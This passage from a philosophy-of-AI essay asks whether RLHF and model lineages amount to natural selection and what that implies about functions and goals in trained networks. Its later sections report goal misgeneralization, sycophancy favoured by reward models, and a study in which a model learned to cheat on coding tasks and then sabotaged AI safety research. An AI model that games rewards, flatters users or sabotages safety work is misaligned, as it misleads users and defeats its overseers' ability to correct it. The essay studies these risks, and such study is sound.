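Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, states the conditions more exactly. The paper asks when training leads language models to preserve real differences in the world, such as whether a piece of code is valid. Its "task ecology" is the mix of tasks that determines which differences matter. Model lineages form a Darwinian population if four conditions hold over some period:

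1. New models inherit much of their structure from older ones, including weights, design, training recipe or data.
2. Inherited changes make lineages differ in the distinctions their models preserve.
3. Developers are more likely to copy or build on a lineage that does better in use.
4. Success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

A single training run doesn't meet these conditions. Dalla Riva calls its steps "developmental optimisation" and treats them as part of how a parent model produces its successor. In a finch, the corresponding stage is growth from egg to adult. On this account, the laws of population change apply only to whole models and their lineages, and RLHF is one source of mutation.

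Suppose models A and B score 60 and 40 on a test of helpfulness, and each supplies half of all chatbots. In the next round, A's successor supplies three quarters and B's one quarter, and RLHF has made each 10 points better than its parent. The average score rises from 50 to 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65. By the Price equation, A's greater success contributes (0.75 − 0.5) × 60 + (0.25 − 0.5) × 40 = 5 of the 15 points. The other 10 are the whole direct effect of RLHF, which counts as change between parent and offspring.

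The comparison with growth is imperfect because a new model can start from its parent's trained weights, whereas a finch that learns to crack seeds does not pass the skill on in its genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among existing variants. AI development can involve both. RLHF's effects can be inherited, which doesn't make the RLHF run itself a case of selection but does give selection among models more heritable variation to act on.

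### Selection in populations of small models

Dalla Riva needs stronger assumptions to apply the standard equations of population genetics. A model's fitness must depend only on its own performance, not on how common other models are. Its chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to its fitness, and its offspring must inherit the distinctions it makes, apart from mutations. Each generation must depend only on the one before it. Lineages then follow the Wright–Fisher model, in which the parent of each new member is drawn at random, weighted by fitness.

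Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 0.2 and a fitness of 1, and the other half has a trait value of 0.8 and a fitness of 2. Two thirds of the parents should come from the fitter half, so the parents' average trait value should be 0.6. With 20 random draws, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.063. If the actual average is 0.68, its standardised residual is about 1.3, meaning that it lies about 1.3 standard deviations above the prediction.

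Dalla Riva ran such a test on a population of very small language models. The root mean square of the standardised residuals (a measure of their typical size) was 1.05. A perfect match would give about 1. The range that should contain 95% of the results contained 96%. Selection was weak but persistently lowered the models' average error.

This close match is expected because the program was written to pick parents by the Wright–Fisher rule, so it is of little use for understanding real AI development. In particular, it is not evidence that companies choose which models to develop in the same way.

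We can learn more about what selection among models can achieve from a separate experiment. The inherited trait was the share of program code in a model's training text that kept its brackets, while the rest of the code had none. The models were trained only to predict the next token, without labels indicating whether brackets matched. A test then measured how much better each model predicted code with matching brackets than the same code with its brackets shuffled.

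| Share of training code with brackets | Advantage on code with matching brackets |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.78 |

When the program selected models by their results on this test, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. In each run, gradient descent only improved the prediction of the text the recipe supplied, and selection between runs changed the recipe. Selection among models can therefore favour an ability that isn't the direct aim of any training run. In an earlier version, the training text included labels for matching brackets, and the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92. That result is less informative because the labels gave models practice at the test itself.

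Dalla Riva doubts that the commercial market meets the assumptions and finds them more plausible for the laboratory populations. Directed engineering and borrowing between companies can speed up the search without changing its target, so Dalla Riva does not see them as the main difficulty. Boudry and Friederich say the same features make AI development less Darwinian. Both views can be right, because a breeder who could foresee the best mutations might reach the same result as blind selection even though selection contributed less to it.

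The serious difficulties are rapid changes in what users want, engineering that changes the objective, and fitness that depends strongly on the competition. For example, the second-best coding model may attract few users if the best one costs the same, while a mediocre model may attract many because it is the only one that handles a neglected language. The Wright–Fisher equations could then predict badly, but natural selection might still occur, as it does among prey whose predators look for the most common colour.

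### Models that reproduce themselves

In the cases so far, people or their programs do the copying, so Zhang and Li's complaint about the swimmer partly applies. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether a language model can reproduce itself and pass on variation, as the programs in Avida do.

| Way of reproducing | Heritable variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights exactly | None | The model can multiply but not evolve |
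| Training each offspring from an inherited text | Yes, from errors in the text | Selection improved copying, and unselected content drifted |
| Copying the weights with random changes | Yes, from changes to the weights | Populations died out, stopped mutating, or improved a little and stalled |
| Teaching a large model's offspring from its parent's output | Possible, through errors in the inherited text | The offspring learned to copy the text but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge |

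The clearest success came from very small models that inherited a text. Over 16 generations in a population of 100, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from about 5.5% to 92%. All 88 models that could still reproduce had descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations. These models had particular parents, and their inherited differences affected how many descendants they left, so this was natural selection by Godfrey-Smith's definition.

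The other changes depended on what Hintze selected for. One lineage, selected for the simple task of catching falling blocks, went from roughly chance performance to a perfect score in 107 steps. Another carried 100 facts that did not affect its success, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of the questions about them.

In another trial, Hintze chose parents by how fast they copied, whether or not their offspring could reproduce. A fast but sterile type filled 99 of the 100 places for parents, and the population died out in the next generation. A measure of fitness therefore has to count descendants that can themselves reproduce, rather than all copies.

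A lineage that copies its weights exactly cannot evolve, because selection needs differences between its members. Selection can still occur between different models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats each running copy of a model, called an instance, as the individual. If a company runs 900 instances of model A and 100 of model B, then reverses the numbers, B's share rises from 10% to 90%. Counting models instead of instances would miss this change, since there are two models before and after. But exact copying creates no new variants, so this selection ends once B has replaced A.

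Random changes to the weights supply variation, but most changes that had an effect damaged the model's ability to reproduce. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out and 12 evolved to stop mutating. A model that doesn't mutate has no damaged offspring, so selection favoured exact copying even though it ended further adaptation. Across all four rates, the models that could still reproduce improved on the block-catching task only from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average.

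Large models face a different obstacle. To produce a new model from scratch, a large model would have to pass on its knowledge by teaching, which is slow and loses information. Hintze tried this with a model of 0.6 billion weights, small by current standards. Producing the teaching text and training one offspring on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a specialised AI chip. The offspring recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. Hintze estimates that making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

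Hintze did not test copying the weights and then training the copy further on a set of texts inherited with variation. Developers already do something similar when they fine-tune an existing model, though they choose the texts themselves. The cost of training a model from scratch is therefore a much smaller obstacle to selection among models that people breed than to large models evolving on their own.

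### Different verdicts at different levels

Model lineages are a better candidate for natural selection than anything inside an RLHF run. They have identifiable parents and inherited traits, and some leave many more successors than others. Performance is very probably part of the reason, and if so, they meet Godfrey-Smith's minimal definition. They are still a marginal case, because much of their improvement comes from deliberate changes between parent and offspring. Nobody has yet measured how much comes from selection.

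A process can be selection at one level and part of an individual's life at another. When a person fights off an infection, natural selection occurs among their B cells, but in human evolution the whole immune response is just something one body does. Similarly, an RLHF run involves selection without reproduction among responses, but in the model's lineage it is a way of producing a new variant.

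The two levels can also favour different traits. A cancer cell that divides quickly leaves more descendants than its neighbours, but it may kill the animal it lives in. In RLHF, selection among responses could favour a flattering style that the reward model overrates, while selection among models could work against that style if it led the developer to withdraw the model. Anyone who says that selection gave a chatbot some trait therefore has to say which level they mean.

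## What each verdict allows one to infer about functions and goals

People who call RLHF a kind of selection often want to infer something from this about the functions or goals of trained systems. Some philosophers argue that training gives parts of a network functions, as evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood, and that some of those parts therefore represent facts about the world. Some AI researchers argue that trained systems will develop goals their makers did not intend, as humans developed goals other than having offspring. The argument about functions requires much less than natural selection, while the argument about goals depends on features of human evolution that many cases of natural selection lack.

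### What a trait is for

Zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, according to the leading theory. This seems backwards, because it explains the stripes by one of their effects. The selected-effects theory of function, as the philosopher Justin Garson explains it, resolves the puzzle by appealing to past effects. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, and those zebras left more offspring than plain ones, so zebras today have stripes. A trait's function is the past effect that explains why the trait was kept.

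The theory separates functions from side effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped hearts spread. The theory also explains how a trait can malfunction. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because a trait's function depends on its history, not on whether it can currently perform that function. If the theory applies to chatbots, part of a network could be malfunctioning even though the computer is carrying out every calculation correctly.

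Genetic evolution is too slow to explain how animals represent new things such as traffic lights, so several philosophers have extended the theory to learning. Fred Dretske based his account of representation and action on learning within a single lifetime. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A red pellet puts the bird's visual system into a certain state, the bird pecks, and the pellet tastes good. The bird's brain then links that state to pecking, partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. On Dretske's account, the state now represents red pellets.

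Ruth Millikan suggested in 1984 that behaviour can undergo a kind of differential reproduction, but she still required things with functions of their own to be copies of earlier things. She also allowed for derived functions. For example, the process that prunes connections between brain cells evolved because it keeps useful ones, so a connection it keeps can derive a function from that process without being a copy of an earlier connection.

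Garson drops the requirement of copying. *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* (Garson and Papineau, 2019) describes a rat entering a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One connection in its brain responds to red things and another to blue things, and both cause it to try to eat. Only the first brings food, so the brain keeps that connection and eliminates the other. Garson and Papineau hold that the surviving connection now has the function of causing the rat to eat. Depending on the version of the theory, the connection's activity represents either edible things or red things.

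They deny that this involves reproduction, even if a successful connection helps a brain cell to form more connections. Similarly, a mother may enjoy her first child so much that she has a second, but the first child is not the second one's parent. Garson argues that requiring copying is arbitrary, because being kept for an effect explains why something exists, and allows for malfunction, just as well as being copied for an effect does.

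The standard objection is that the theory would give functions to Kingsbury's beach rocks too, although a rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Garson answered that functions arise only in a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and scattered rocks do not. Critics then imagined rocks that do, because they smash together in a rockfall or a tumbler. Requiring reproduction would not solve the problem either. If a machine copied ball bearings that fell into gaps, and smooth ones fell in more often, smooth bearings would multiply, but their smoothness would not have a function. Garson concedes that one of the critics has shown that the theory needs substantial revision, so it is still unclear which kinds of retention produce functions.

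### Functions in trained networks

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of a language model trained only on text can be about things it has never encountered, such as dogs or thunderstorms, regardless of the meaning human readers give to its output. They propose that such a state must both carry information about something in the world and have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

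The information can be indirect. Most people learned about enriched uranium from other people's words, and their thoughts are still about uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, and RLHF is the clearest way to do so. If raters prefer accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that help the model produce them, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this claim to subjects where training emphasised accuracy. In their 2026 summary for the Brains Blog, they add that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

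By the theory's standard, a state's function depends on which of its effects training rewarded. RLHF directly rewards high scores from a model of human preferences, not truth. Suppose the raters are right about 95 of 100 questions. A state that tracks what the raters believe helps to earn reward on all 100, while one that tracks the facts does so on only 95. Training could then produce states whose function is to track raters' opinions. This is less likely when the reward comes from a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, though a faulty checker has the same effect.

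Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can be enough. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. They found patterns in its activity that encoded whether each square held the current player's piece, held the opponent's piece or was empty. When they altered these patterns to switch the owner of a piece, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Training presumably kept the patterns because they helped to predict legal moves.

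If this argument works, functions do not require natural selection, or even RLHF's selection among responses, because pretraining is instruction in Darden and Cain's sense. Butlin reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Nicholas Shea, who treats learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that don't. For Shea, this kind of retention is enough to produce functions, whether or not the weights belong to a population.

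| Account | What the history must include | Whether RLHF has it |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan, direct functions | Copies of earlier items | No, unless later responses count as copies |
| Millikan, derived functions | Production by something that itself has a function | Probably, because people designed the training method for a purpose |
| Garson | Retention for an effect, among items that affect one another's chances | Yes for competing ways of responding, no for the single set of weights |
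| Shea and Butlin | Features that last because of feedback on their effects | Yes |

The verdict on natural selection therefore matters only to people who think functions require copying, and even they may allow derived functions. The same is true for theories of selection in the brain. Fernando et al. (2012) describe most of these theories as "selectionist but not truly Darwinian", because the theories have no identified unit that copies itself and passes on variation.

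### Objections to functions from training

One objection is that AI systems are tools, so their functions come from the people who use them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a chatbot has the function of answering factual questions if people deploy it for that, whatever task it was trained on. Whatever a part of the network does to help answer those questions is then that part's function, even if the engineers do not know about it. Similarly, Roman builders knew that their concrete lasted well in seawater but did not know that tiny mineral plates inside it resisted fractures. On this view, resisting fractures was still the plates' function.

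This proposal is useful for explaining how a network does its present job, but less useful for explaining why it contains parts that do not help. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give medical information, and part of the network produces flattery because raters liked it. The flattery does not make the information more accurate, so that part has no deployment function. Explaining why it is there requires looking at what training rewarded. The two kinds of function explain different things, so there seems to be no need to choose one for every purpose.

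Another objection concerns an untrained network that has, by coincidence, exactly the same weights as a trained one. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its internal states would at first represent nothing, because they have no history. Yet it would give the same answers as the trained network, so whether a state has a selected-effects function cannot, by itself, affect what a network does next. A training history is still useful evidence about behaviour, because states that training kept for an effect probably still have that effect.

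### Having a function and having a goal

A heart has a function but no goals. In Butlin's account, a system has goals only if it learned to produce some outputs because of what they lead to. Butlin applies this distinction to AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs. Patterns of activity that respond to pandas have the function of producing the label "panda", but AlexNet has no goals, because its training compared each label with the right answer and did not depend on what the label led to.

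Q-learning, which DeepMind used in a system that learned to play Atari games, shows how this happens. The system estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action and adjusts the estimate in proportion to

reward now + discount × estimated value of the best next action − present estimate.

Suppose picking up a coin earns 1 and ends the game, while opening a door earns nothing but leads to treasure worth 10. Estimates start at zero, and the discount is 0.9. Once the system has learned that taking the treasure is worth 10, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the door then rises towards 9, above the coin's 1, so the system opens the door because doing so leads to the treasure.

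RLHF probably passes this test and so gives rise to goals in Butlin's sense, though only within a response. Butlin excludes systems that only learn which of several levers gives the most reward, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next. Basic RLHF looks similar if the whole response counts as one output, since the model receives one score and then starts again with an unrelated prompt. But if each token counts as an output, it becomes part of the input for the next token, and the score for the whole response affects how training adjusts every token choice. A model can learn to begin by listing the numbers because this leads to a correct count 50 tokens later. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model runs programs and reads the results, passes the test much more clearly.

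We can infer little from goals of this kind about how a system will behave in new circumstances. Butlin denies that a network would have goals if it had merely learned to imitate perfectly the behaviour of one that does, although an observer could not tell the two apart. The system's history also does not determine how to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or simply to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. For a chatbot, the candidates might include helping users, pleasing them and getting high scores, all of which would have earned much the same reward in training.

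### From human evolution to AI goals

The choice between such candidates is central to an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that led their carriers to have more surviving descendants.
2. It did not give humans a general desire to spread their genes. It gave them narrower desires, such as a taste for sugar and an interest in sex, which tended to have that result at the time.
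3. When circumstances changed, people kept the desires and lost some of the result. They now use contraception and sweeteners that provide almost no energy.
4. Training also favours whatever produces good results at the time, so an AI may come to want things that merely went along with those results.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the mismatch to be disastrous in a sufficiently capable AI, but the four steps alone support only the conclusion that a mismatch is possible.

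The second step could also be a reason for optimism. Selection favoured particular traits, such as sexual desire and care for infants, and most people still have them. It never favoured a desire to maximise descendants, since our ancestors had no concept of a gene. A language model, by contrast, already has some concept of helpfulness from its pretraining text, so training could strengthen a tendency to pursue helpfulness directly. This weakens the comparison but does not remove the worry, because the same text also contains concepts such as flattery and cheating.

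### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution changes genes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training changes the weights, which store what the network has learned. When an animal dies, what it has learned is lost unless others have learned it too. If a chatbot learns to flatter people, its developers can penalise the flattery and change the network that produces it, but evolution had no comparable way to correct a person's taste for sweeteners.

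Pope mainly argues against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of our methods for controlling them, as human abilities leapt ahead of genetic evolution. He attributes the human leap to culture, which removed a bottleneck on passing learning between generations. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. Before culture, nearly all of this learning was lost at each death. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000, the next generation receives the equivalent of more than 100,000 updates.

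AI training has no comparable bottleneck, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large network. They do not run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then slightly adjust the starting conditions. Pope mentions a method with two levels of learning that used 10 to 40 times as much computation at the inner level as at the outer one, and later researchers removed almost all of the inner level with little loss. New models often started from scratch, but each used far more computing power than the last, so reusing earlier work would not have produced a leap as large as the human one.

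This is a strong reply to the prediction that AI will leap ahead suddenly for the same reason humans did. Pope accepts that AI could advance quickly for other reasons, for example if AI systems did AI research, but he thinks those need to be studied directly. In a 2025 review of the debate, Steven Byrnes argues that the comparison with humans becomes more relevant for systems that keep learning on their own. A model that learned a lot between rounds of training, without supervision, would meet part of Pope's own description of the human case.

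### Why the worry about motives survives

Pope's reply is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a mismatch of motives can arise without a bottleneck, whenever training tests behaviour and two different motives would produce the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained system often ran past the coin to the end. Training had acted directly on what the system learned, as Pope says it does, but the system still learned something other than what the researchers intended.

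Such cases are hard to prevent because training barely distinguishes between motives that rarely lead to different behaviour. Suppose two motives lead to the same behaviour except on one prompt in 1,000, where the better one earns 1 and the other earns 0. Their average rewards differ by 0.001. If we treat the motives like the competing answers in the Canberra example, with β = 0.2, the ideal result of RLHF multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0.001 / 0.2), or about 1.005. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which motive was more likely before training. The behavioural selection model includes this influence as "implicit priors".

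Developers can increase the difference by adding prompts on which the motives lead to different behaviour, if they can think of such prompts. This part of Pope's objection is still correct, because developers can look for a mismatch, change the training and try again within weeks, whereas nobody was checking whether early humans cared about their genes.

Later experiments support the claim that rewarding a behaviour does not settle what a model learns from it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and became more likely to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging AI safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This also shows that developers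 can influence what a model learns by means that have no obvious counterpart in evolution.

### The features each inference needs

An analogy can support one of these inferences but not another, because the inferences rely on different shared features. Hesse requires causal relations to connect the parts of an analogy, and this requirement applies to each inference separately.

| Inference from human evolution | Shared feature it needs | Whether RLHF has it |
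|---|---|---|
| A system may acquire motives that nobody intended | Selection on behaviour alone | Largely. The reward depends on what the model writes, not on why it writes it |
| Unintended motives may go unnoticed and appear later | A changed environment | Yes, whenever users or tasks differ from those in training, though developers can retrain the model |
| The motives will be as haphazard as evolution's results | Blind variation | Only in part. Responses vary by chance, but pretraining makes some far likelier than others, and the changes to the weights have a calculated direction |
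| Abilities will leap ahead as they did with human culture | A bottleneck through the genome | No. The weights carry forward what the network has learned |

Blind variation matters mainly to the stronger claim that an AI's motives will be alien to us. Chance mutations strongly influenced which desires our ancestors evolved. RLHF starts from a network that has learned to imitate human writing, which makes some motives more likely than others before any reward is given. RLHF also calculates the direction of each change to the network, but this does not ensure that the network acquires the intended motive. The calculation uses only the reward, so it can lead efficiently to the wrong result.

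Even a verdict that RLHF is natural selection would not fill the gaps in the table. B cells undergo natural selection in the full sense, but they don't come to want anything, and no culture takes over from their genes. To infer an AI's goals, one needs evidence that its training shares the features of human evolution that produced human desires. Where RLHF has those features, the lack of reproduction does not weaken the inference.
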